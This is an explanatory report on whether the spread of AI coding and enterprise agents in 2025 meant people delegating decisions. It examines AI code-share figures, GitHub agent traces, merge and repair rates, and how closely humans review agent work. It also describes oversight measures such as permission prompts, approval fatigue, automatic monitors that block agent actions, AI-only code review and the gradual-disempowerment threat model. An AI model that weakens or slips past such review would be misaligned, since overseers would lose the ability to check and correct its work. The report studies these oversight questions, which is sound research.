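# Did the spread of AI coding and enterprise agents in 2025 show that people were delegating decisions?

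## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI system

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as running code or sending messages, until it judges that a goal has been met. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) dates the emergence of coding agents as a product category to the first half of 2025. Agents for office work, customer service and research spread alongside them. AI companies, academics and survey firms published many figures on these developments, including the share of code that AI wrote, the number of changes that agents submitted to public projects, and the number of firms using agents. Some readers took the figures as early evidence that people had begun to delegate decisions to machines.

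Most of the figures count work that AI did. Whether people also delegated decisions is a separate question that depends on how an agent operates and on what "delegate" means.

### How an agent works

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, which changes nothing until a person acts on it. Code completion, an earlier form of AI help for programmers, suggests the next line or block of code inside the editor, and the programmer keeps the suggestion or types over it. An agent can run on the same sort of model, but it also has software around the model, called the harness, that carries out the actions the model specifies. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, attributes the whole difference to tools, which let the model edit files, run commands and reach outside services. Without them, the model can only respond with text.

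The loop goes like this:

1. A person types a task, and the harness sends it to the model with a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, for instance a request to run the project's tests.
3. If the action is a sensitive one, the harness may ask the person for permission. This step is optional.
4. The harness runs the tool.
5. The harness adds the result to the record of the session and sends the record back to the model, which proposes the next action in the light of it.
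6. The loop stops when the model returns a closing message instead of another request.

If a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests, it might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of such tool calls, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent. Bolin adds that a software agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, with the closing message little more than a notice that the work is over.

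Two of these steps affect who decides. One is stopping. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the person then finds out whether that judgment was right. The other is permission, which is a setting. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from a developer who approves each action by hand to one who has the harness accept anything the model requests. Two people using the same agent for the same task can therefore keep very different amounts of control.

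### The claim about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without an AI system suddenly seizing power. In its account, institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to do the work. As AI replaced human labor and thinking, that dependence would fade, and explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice would lose some of their force. Losses in one domain would then feed losses in the others, until the process was effectively irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes this scenario and a related one, but the argument explains why people read adoption figures so closely. An agent takes over work that a person used to do, including the small choices inside it, so a steep rise in the use of agents looked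 like the start of that process.

Kulveit and colleagues were more careful on this point than some of their readers. They wrote that people had so far delegated few choices to AI, and they expected competition to push firms toward handing over authority later. As one way to watch for it, they proposed to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. That is a far narrower quantity than lines of code or numbers of users, and much harder to collect. (Whether more delegation lowers human control overall is a further question, for which researchers have built formal measures.)

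### Assistance, task delegation and decision delegation

In August 2025 GitHub, the code-hosting company, told its customers that they could "delegate tasks" to its Copilot coding agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), the agent works in the background, opens a pull request (a proposed change to a code base) and asks for a review. The change takes effect when someone merges it, so the user keeps the final say. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation more narrowly. In their view, it involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as splitting work into parts, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. People could therefore delegate many more tasks in GitHub's sense without handing over much responsibility or authority.

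In task assistance, AI does part of a piece of work while a person chooses the goal and approach and judges the result. In task delegation, a person hands over a whole piece of work but still sets its goal and can check the result. In decision delegation, the AI system's choice determines what happens, and no person effectively reviews it before it takes effect. A decision is consequential if it is hard to reverse or materially affects people's money, work, health, rights or safety. Anthropic divides usage into automation, where the AI carries out the task, and augmentation, where the person works through it with the AI. These categories don't correspond to the terms above, since a person may still check a fully automated task before using the result.

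Under the definition of decision delegation, human review must be effective to count. Companies often describe a system as having a human in the loop, which means that a person approves, corrects or reviews its actions at some point, however well or badly. A clerk who clicks "approve" on three hundred AI-drafted refund decisions an hour is rubber-stamping, which means approving output without a review that would catch its errors, and has in effect delegated the refunds. People can also delegate decisions without using an agent. An employer who rejects job applicants based on a chatbot's ranking, without reading the applications, has delegated a consequential decision to a program that only returned text.

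### Four questions to ask of any figure

To place a case among these terms, one needs the answers to four questions:

- Who set the goal?
- Who chose the method?
- Who could check the result before it took effect?
- What was at stake if the result was wrong and could not be undone?

The goal includes the standard for what counts as finished. In nearly all the uses that the 2025 figures cover, a person typed the request and so set at least the outline of the goal. A vague request, though, leaves much of the goal for the model to fill in.

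*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It illustrates the levels with one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, handled at each level by an agent with the same model and tools. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request. When the user is an approver, the agent makes its own plan, picks its own datasets and comes back only when it needs a password or a sign-off. When the user is an observer, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user's only control along the way is an off-switch. The paper argues that autonomy is a choice developers make about a product, which means that a benchmark score or a new model release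 is poor evidence of how much anyone has delegated.

Tomašev and colleagues note that software can easily verify a mathematical proof, while validating open-ended research takes expensive human labor. When checking an answer takes nearly as much work as producing it, people will probably skip the check, even if the procedure allows for one. Feng and colleagues argue that if an agent needs only a simple click from its user to go ahead, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no approval.

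The stakes of a decision should be considered separately from the agent's autonomy, because a fully autonomous agent can be harmless. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, an example from Feng and colleagues, could run unsupervised all day without doing harm. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether they have side effects in the real world. A person can easily discard a draft email or remove a flag from a database entry, but sending the email, executing a financial trade or deleting the database is hard to undo. Telling an agent to ask before it does anything important is not enough, because, as Feng and colleagues observe, it may be hard for the agent to determine reliably which actions are important.

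### One payment bug at four levels

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. The checkout page sends a payment request, the connection times out, and the page sends the request again even though the first one went through. A common fix is to give each purchase a unique identifier so that the payment processor ignores repeat requests.

A developer using code completion reads the complaints, traces the double charge to the repeated request and chooses the identifier as the fix. She types the name of a new function, and the tool fills in the body, perhaps forty lines. She reads them, runs the tests and sends the change to a colleague. This is task assistance because she diagnosed the problem and decided how to fix it, even though AI wrote nearly all of the code.

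Now she gives the complaint to an agent and asks it to find and fix the cause, but requires it to get her approval for every command and edit. The agent searches the code, reproduces the error and proposes a remedy, which may be the identifier or something she had not thought of. This is task delegation under close supervision, because she handed over the whole bug and the method came from the model. If she had named the remedy and the file herself, it would still be close to assistance.

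It is uncertain how closely people supervise agents in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show inattention, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The share of bad actions that users caught would be better evidence. Anthropic also published the 97% figure, in August 2026, to justify a new default under which an automatic classifier reviews most actions in place of the user. Even so, a user's approval of every step is weak evidence that they checked what they were approving.

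In the next arrangement, the developer assigns a bug to an agent, which works alone and opens a pull request when it finishes. A person then reads the complete change before it reaches customers. GitHub's agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, so a human must do both. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked for the change does not count, and another reviewer has to give one. This is still task delegation. Reading a finished change once may well be a better check than approving sixty commands one at a time, so fewer approvals need not mean less control.

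Stripe, a payments company, works this way on code that handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year. Its engineers start agents called minions, usually from a chat message, on machines with no access to live systems or the internet, which is why Stripe lets them run without permission prompts. Stripe's *Minions* reports that over a thousand pull requests merged each week were written entirely by minions and reviewed by people. A follow-up post from Stripe raised the count to over 1,300, which InfoQ (2026) reported in March. These are Stripe's own numbers, and they don't include the pull requests that engineers rejected or the time reviewers spent on each one. But if the account is accurate, AI wrote all of the code in those changes and a person reviewed each one before it reached customers.

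Finally, the shop lets the agent merge its own fix and release it to the live site as soon as the automated tests pass. This is decision delegation, and the decision is consequential because it affects people's money. Suppose the fix has a subtle error that gives two separate purchases by one customer the same identifier. The payment processor ignores the second purchase as a repeat, and the shop learns of the error from lost payments or angry emails. Claude Code can undo its edits to files, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo actions on databases, outside services or deployments.

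Someone at the shop did decide to let the agent deploy, so in part the human decision only moved to an earlier date. A sensible permission can also be narrow, covering spelling corrections, for example, and excluding payments. But the person who granted it never saw this particular fix, so whether it was good enough to go live depended on the model's output and the tests.

| Arrangement | Who set the goal | Who chose the method | Who could check before it took effect | A wrong fix |
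|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Developer | Developer | Developer and colleague | A person can discard it before release |
| Agent, every step approved | Developer | Mostly the agent | Developer, step by step | A person can discard it before release |
| Agent, pull request reviewed | Developer | Agent | Reviewer, once, on the whole change | A person can discard it before release |
| Agent deploys the fix | Developer | Agent | Nobody; automated tests only | It reaches customers first |

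AI wrote the code in every row, so a statistic on the share of code written by AI would include the same forty lines each time. If asked in a survey whether it used AI agents, the shop would answer "yes" in each of the last three rows.

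## The share of code written by AI

Most of the early figures on how much code AI writes came from executives. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Google's figure rose to 50% in the fall of 2025 and to 75% in April 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Salesforce, a business-software company, gave a similar figure.

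These numbers may not measure the same thing. Google's figure is for new code. Nadella's remark, as Nolan reports it, is about code in general, which could mean last month's additions or everything the company has stored. Microsoft has decades of old code, so 30% of the whole stock would be far more AI output than 30% of a month's additions. The figures also depend on whether they include suggestions that a programmer accepted and then rewrote, and executives seldom specify such details.

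Pichai said that engineers review and accept the AI-written code. If so, a person can check the result before it takes effect, and the growth from 25% to 75% is growth in assistance or task delegation. The percentage doesn't measure how closely engineers read the code.

### Amodei's forecast

Anthropic's share drew closer scrutiny because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a forecast with a deadline. In March 2025 he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and possibly essentially all of it within twelve. In the same answer, he said the programmer would still need to specify the conditions, the app as a whole and the "overall design decision". So the forecast was about execution decisions, which concern how to do a piece of work. People would still make most planning decisions, about what to do and what counts as done, even if AI wrote all the code.

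In September, at the end of the six months, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Some news articles reported the 90% as a figure for the whole company.

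Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, collected these statements and disputed the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He charitably read the forecast as being about Anthropic alone, since it would look much worse as a forecast about all professional programming. He believed that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams and something more like 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included all code that was at all useful, even scripts that someone ran once. Greenblatt relied on private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public remarks, so his 50% is an informed estimate rather than a measurement.

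Greenblatt also doubted that a 90% share would be as significant as it sounded. AI makes it easy to generate low-value code, which raises the AI share while adding little to output. Employees of a company that sells a coding tool may also use it as much as they can, partly to learn how to use it well and partly to test it. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a 90% share would be less than twice as productive. He argued that if Anthropic considered the number important, it should publish it in an official document and explain what it included.

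People at Anthropic continued to give different numbers. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A company spokesperson put the share at between 70% and 90%, Nolan reports.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The measure counts lines merged to production. According to a footnote, leaders' estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. The footnote also describes the 80% figure as conservative, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. People therefore typed less than a fifth of the merged lines by hand.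 The measure is close to what Greenblatt had asked for, though it is still the company's own count.

Greenblatt had expected the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after it was made, between December 2025 and June 2026. The May figure falls inside that window, but it is a lower bound, so it is unclear whether the true share of merged lines had reached 90% by then. Amodei was probably wrong about the date by at least several months. But the share rose from a few percent to over 80% in fifteen months, so anyone who dismissed his forecast entirely in the fall of 2025 was more wrong than he was.

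### Choosing the denominator

Much of this dispute was about which code to count. Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month, and AI wrote 5,000 of them. The team also runs 30,000 lines of one-off scripts, short programs that do things like rename a batch of files or draw a chart for a meeting and are then discarded. AI wrote 29,000 of those lines. AI's share is 50% if only merged code counts, but 85% if the scripts are included.

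| Code counted | Total lines | Lines AI wrote | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| One-off scripts | 30,000 | 29,000 | 97% |
| Both together | 40,000 | 34,000 | 85% |

Two members of the team could truthfully report different shares, 50% and 85%, for the same month of work. Greenblatt's lower and higher estimates for Anthropic differ in the same way.

Merged code is usually the better denominator for questions about delegation, since other people build on it and customers may depend on it, while a throwaway script mostly matters to the person who ran it. But both denominators weight every line equally, even though a ten-line script that deletes the wrong customer records does more damage than a thousand merged lines of help text.

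The AI share of code can also rise to 80% without people writing any less than before, if the total grows enough. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in 2026, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800, the remaining 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. People probably type far fewer than 160 lines, because some of the remainder is generated automatically and some staff say they have stopped writing code altogether.

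Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. This matters for gradual disempowerment because Kulveit and colleagues were concerned with AI replacing human participation. A rising share could reflect replacement or added work, and the percentage is the same in either case. (Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity over quality.)

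### An estimate from outside the companies

Researchers can avoid company counts by trying to identify which parts of public code AI wrote. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) did this in *Who is using AI to code?* for functions in the programming language Python. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

To train a classifier to tell AI code from human code, the researchers needed examples of known origin. For human code, they took functions that programmers had put on GitHub in 2018, before capable code-writing models existed, and added some from later test collections, for a total of 4,000. To make matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Using two models made the AI version less likely to echo the human one. They held back a fifth of the examples to test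 the classifier. For a random pair of one AI function and one human function, it gave the AI function the higher score about 96% of the time.

Even a good classifier misses some AI-written code and wrongly flags some human code, so the researchers adjusted for both errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If it flags 34% of the functions in a sample, the estimated AI share is (34 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 30%.

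By this method's estimate, AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors by December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. The researchers also compared each developer's output across quarters. Going from no AI use to 30% was associated with a 2.4% rise in commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project.

Daniotti and colleagues (2026) revised these numbers in the version published in *Science* in January, which used about 31 million commits instead of the preprint's 80 million. They estimated the US share at 29% and the rise in commits at 3.6%. Senior developers accounted for the whole increase. The researchers found no statistically significant effect for early-career developers, even though newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%.

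One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes. If so, AI wrote the largest share of code for the people least able to check it, which would be a reason to worry about the quality of the checking, even where a person formally accepted every function.

The estimate covers open-source Python and may not hold for companies' private code in other languages. The rise in commits is a correlation within each developer's record, and according to the preprint, the study's design is not optimized for identifying causes. Errors in measuring AI use probably make the effect look smaller than it is. Neither version measures the quality of the code.

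The classifier itself is harder to judge. The researchers trained it on output from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and newer models may write in a different style. For the *Science* version, they tested it on code from real conversations with chatbots and on newer models, which the dataset *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) lists as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3. It still worked, with somewhat lower accuracy. Functions that an AI drafted and a programmer half rewrote are presumably the hardest to classify, and programmers often work this way.

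The researchers note that their 29% is close to the figures for coding at Microsoft and Amazon, and they take this as a sign that it may hold beyond open-source Python. This is only weak support, because the companies were not necessarily counting functions or even new code. People also tend to leave out the unit when they repeat the result. For example, the lead author's own institute, Complexity Science Hub, titled its announcement *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, which refers to software code in general.

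For the question of delegation, the date of the data is probably the most useful thing about this study. It ends in December 2024, just before coding agents emerged as a product category. Programmers at that time mostly got AI code from completion tools and chatbots, so AI's share of new Python functions in the United States reached nearly a third mainly through task assistance. (Agents came later, and researchers can count some of their work on GitHub by the traces they leave.)

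### Who wrote the code and who made the decisions

As the payment bug showed, the same AI-written lines can reach customers with or without a person's review. A higher AI share can also go with more human control. One team might let AI write all its code but choose each feature itself and read each change before release. Another might write 90% of its code by hand and let an agent write and release the other 10% without review, including the code that sets customers' prices. Only the second team has delegated a consequential decision, even though its AI share is much lower.

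Authorship is still relevant because writing code involves many small choices that no request spells out, such as how to round a fraction of a cent or what to do when a customer's address is missing. A programmer who types the code has at least had a chance to notice these choices. If AI writes it, a person may see them only in review, so review matters more as AI's share of the code grows.

Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. If engineers merge eight times as many lines and reviewers give each line as much attention as before, reviewing takes about eight times as long. A company in that position can let changes wait, read them less carefully or automate part of the review. Anthropic has at least automated part of it, by having Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When the company tested the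 tool on its past code, it found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that led to incidents on claude.ai. If people relied on the tool and stopped reading the changes themselves, Anthropic would have delegated the decision to merge, but the share of code written by Claude might not change.

In the same document, Anthropic writes that as of mid-2026, people supply the goal of an engineering task but no longer need to supply the method, and that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose. That matches task delegation, at least where engineers use Claude this way.

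In September 2026, the company published a more direct measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates who leads the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization, that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI operates with no human in the loop. Raj (2026) explains in *AI is now building AI* that the AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

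The February value matters most for the 2025 evidence. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, and a month later Claude led less than 1% of its research and development. The two measures don't cover the same work, since research also includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. But such a wide gap is hard to explain unless people were closely directing most of the work in which Claude wrote the code.

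Even at AL4, a person gives the prompt and supervises, so the 26% is evidence that people delegated tasks but does not, on its own, show that they delegated decisions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5, by contrast, as a level at which an AI system would identify a problem, determine what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic rated none of its measured work at AL5.

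There are reasons for caution about the index. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. In effect, the company's AI judged how much of the work the company's AI had led, on the basis of what employees happened to write down. The ratings could be too generous or too strict, and some of the rise since February may come from changes in what people record. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, who would monitor key metrics among other things. (It has also surveyed its staff about how they use Claude, which gives a separate view of the same work.)

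It's also unclear how much oversight "supervises" implies. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, which sends about 50 cases to a person. Both systems look for threats and bad behavior. Employees presumably also check the ordinary results of their own agents, so people review more than those 50 cases a week. But with 30,000 agents running at once, people are unlikely to follow most of them step by step, and supervision probably consists mainly of looking at what an agent has produced when it finishes.

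## What public repositories show about coding agents

Researchers outside the AI companies can't watch employees supervise agents, but many agents leave explicit marks, such as signatures and account names, on their work in public GitHub projects. Researchers can search for these marks, whereas the Python classifier had to infer authorship from style. They can then follow each change to see whether people accepted it, revised it or had to repair it later.

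### The traces agents leave

Four kinds of trace are common:

- Guidance and configuration files. A project may keep a file called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md with instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests, or a settings file that lists what an agent may do without asking.
- Co-author lines. Claude Code by default adds a line to the message of each commit that names Claude as co-author.
- Bot accounts. Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, opens pull requests from an account of its own.
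- Branch names. Programmers usually prepare a change on a branch, a parallel version of the code. Codex gives its branches names that begin with "codex/".

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, counted such traces on GitHub on October 20, 2025. They found about 2.7 million commits with Anthropic's co-author address. For Codex, they found only about 300 commits with an OpenAI address but 2.1 million matches for its branch prefix. A study based only on commit signatures would have missed nearly all the work of Codex, one of the most widely used agents.

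Every kind of trace can miss some agent use. A developer can turn off Claude Code's co-author line with one setting, commit the agent's code herself, or keep her guidance files in a separate repository. Robbes and colleagues found a project with a script that automatically removed the labels Codex attached to its pull requests.

The traces can also overstate use. A guidance file may be left over from a brief trial. Many projects combine all of a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, so a change that an agent only touched up can look entirely AI-assisted. The co-author line is the same however much of the code the developer read or rewrote.

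Annotators checked roughly 400 each of flagged files, commits and pull requests, and at most about 2% of any group were clearly false matches. A trace is therefore good evidence that someone used an agent, but not of how much the agent did or how closely anyone watched it.

### What counts as adoption

In late 2025, the team estimated that between 15 and 20% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents. By February 21, 2026, it estimated 22.20% to 28.66% of 128,018 projects. Some of that increase could come from a longer list of traces. But the researchers also used the same list throughout to date each project's adoption by its earliest trace. By that measure, adoption grew quickly from the spring of 2025, then growth slowed in the fall and accelerated sharply at the start of 2026.

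The sample leaves out most of GitHub because a project needed at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some recent activity to be included. These are mostly maintained projects, which makes the result more interesting than a count that included abandoned exercises.

The lower figure, 22.20% of the sample, is a count of projects with visible signs of an agent. In 15,467 projects, the researchers found an agent's file, or an entry for one in the list of files to keep out of the repository. Another 12,951 had neither, but had at least one commit with an agent's trace. The upper figure, 28.66%, is an extrapolation. Only 61% of the projects with agent files or entries had visible agent commits. If the same share of adopters without files have visible agent commits, the 12,951 projects represent about 21,220 (12,951 / 0.6103). Robbes and colleagues call this "a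 very rough approximation". It may well be too high, since in some projects with a guidance file but no agent commits, probably nobody uses an agent.

"Adoption" therefore means a project had at least one trace. A project where one contributor once used Claude to fix a typo counts the same as one written largely by agents.

The researchers also measured how heavily projects used agents, calling use "pervasive" if agents assisted more than 20% of commits since adoption. Among projects with at least ten commits since adoption, this held for 24% of those with both agent files and visible agent commits, and 15% of those with only visible agent commits. That comes to about 3,550 projects, or under 3% of the full sample. Hidden agent commits would raise the number, perhaps by a lot, but visible pervasive use was far less common than adoption, which reached about a quarter of projects. Bigger projects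 were more likely to have agent files, yet agents assisted a smaller share of their commits.

In a random sample of 790 commits by Claude Code, about 36% added features, 30% fixed bugs, 11% changed documentation and 7% were chores such as updating dependencies. In an earlier study of human commits, 31% were chores and 17% added features. Agent-assisted commits were also larger, with a median of 31 added lines, compared with 11 for people working without a visible agent.

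A new feature involves more choices than a version update, so agents were probably making many execution decisions. However, the classification relied mainly on commit messages, which record that a feature was added but not who thought of it or whether a maintainer specified it in detail or in one vague sentence.

### From submission to merge

Pull requests are more informative, because they have an outcome. Much of the research on them uses AIDev, a dataset that Hao Li and colleagues assembled from GitHub. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) describes the November 2025 version, which has 932,791 pull requests from five agents: Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. The dataset includes comments, reviews and commits for 33,596 of these. Codex accounts for almost two-thirds of these detailed records and Claude Code for only 459, so averages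 across the dataset mostly describe Codex. The dataset has nothing from projects that ban AI-generated contributions.

Merge rates differ widely by agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) traced 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python projects up to November 2025. Projects merged 77% of them overall, but 90% of those from Codex and 38% of those from Devin. The gap may partly reflect how people use the two products. Codex's commits appear under the developer's own login, and developers can discard a bad result before submitting it, which leaves no trace on GitHub.

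The best-known early figures come from a smaller collection, described in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched for pull requests submitted between Claude Code's release on February 24, 2025 and the end of April whose descriptions contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". They kept 567 from 157 projects and matched them with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without visible agent help.

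| | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 567 | 567 |
| Merged | 475 (83.8%) | 516 (91.0%) |
| Merged with no further commits | 261 | 302 |
| Unmodified share of merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Unmodified share of all submitted | 46.0% | 53.3% |

Projects merged 83.8% of Claude's pull requests, and 54.9% of those were merged unchanged. Of all submissions, projects merged 46% unchanged, merged 38% after revision, and rejected 16%. The 83.8% and 54.9% are often quoted together, so readers can easily mistake the second for a share of all submissions.

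The researchers counted a pull request as "unmodified" if it had a single commit when it merged. This doesn't capture anything that happened on the developer's machine before the pull request opened. The developer might have asked Claude for several revisions, or rewritten the code by hand, before submitting that commit.

Among the 214 merged pull requests that were revised, nearly half the revisions included bug fixes. Claude co-authored commits in 41% of them, so a revision does not necessarily mean that a person rewrote the code. Rejections are just as hard to interpret, because Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 64% of the 92 rejected pull requests, and some submitters had only wanted to trigger automated tests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 pull requests, concludes that outcomes alone are not enough to judge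 how well an agent did.

Read optimistically, these figures describe task delegation, in which people kept the power to refuse the agents' work and used it on about one submission in six. A more worrying possibility is that reviewers rubber-stamped many of the unchanged merges. The 46% figure fits both readings, since reviewers may merge code unchanged because it is good or because they haven't checked it carefully. But projects merged human work unchanged slightly more often, and about as quickly (a median of 1.04 hours, against 1.23 for Claude Code). If an unchanged merge within about an hour is a sign of weak review, open-source projects had weak review before agents arrived.

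### Repairs after the merge

If reviewers were approving bad code, some of it should have needed repair later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for such repairs in the AIDev records of projects with at least 500 stars. For each merged pull request, they searched the same project for a bug fix that merged within the next 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. Such overlap is often coincidental, so they used a language model to judge whether the later change fixed the earlier one, and checked samples of its judgments by hand. The model was right in about 90% of the cases it classified as fixes.

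Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. Within the same projects and over the same period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agent code therefore probably did need more repair, but the difference could be small, and verified fixes were uncommon for both groups. The method misses bugs that took longer than a month to surface or that someone fixed in a different file.

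Mazloomzadeh and colleagues got a result more favorable to agents. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones in Python projects and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as human changes or less often, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. The two studies used different projects and definitions of a defect, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together, they make it unlikely that maintainers were merging large amounts of plainly broken code. They are weaker evidence about subtle errors, which a weak review is most likely to miss.

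The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. People opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened the rest. The share opened by people was highest for Codex, at 38%. Agents other than Codex wrote every commit in 76% of the pull requests they opened to make these fixes. Codex is excluded from that figure because its commits can't be distinguished from the developer's own.

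It would be a mistake to conclude that agents were maintaining these projects by themselves. A user may have reported the bug, and a maintainer may have told the agent to fix it; the researchers recorded who opened the fix and who committed the code, not who noticed the problem. The pattern also changes for maintenance in general. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues that tracked 508 agent-generated files and found that people authored 83.2% of the commits. (Some of those may be Codex's work under a human login.)

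### Who reviewed the pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 detailed AIDev records, which come from projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review of any kind for 61% of the agents' pull requests. When there was a review, AI tools often wrote all of it, and only 16% of the pull requests had visible human participation.

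Many of these projects may review very little code from anyone, which would weaken this as evidence that agents' work in particular gets little review. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agent and human pull requests within the same projects. The table gives each group as a share of all pull requests, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Recorded review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
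|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing agents' work about as often as in reviewing each other's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. The researchers counted nearly everything else as human review, including "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks", so the table overstates real scrutiny in both columns.

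Other measurements of code review give mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks. In 332 consistently active projects, review rates were 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others, with a median gap of 8 points. There was no consistent gap when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI may account for much of the difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. People may have reviewed AI code less often but put more work into the reviews they did.

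Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases in which one AI tool submits code and the same tool or another one reviews it. They note that a person may also have reviewed the same pull request outside their data, so people were not necessarily excluded.

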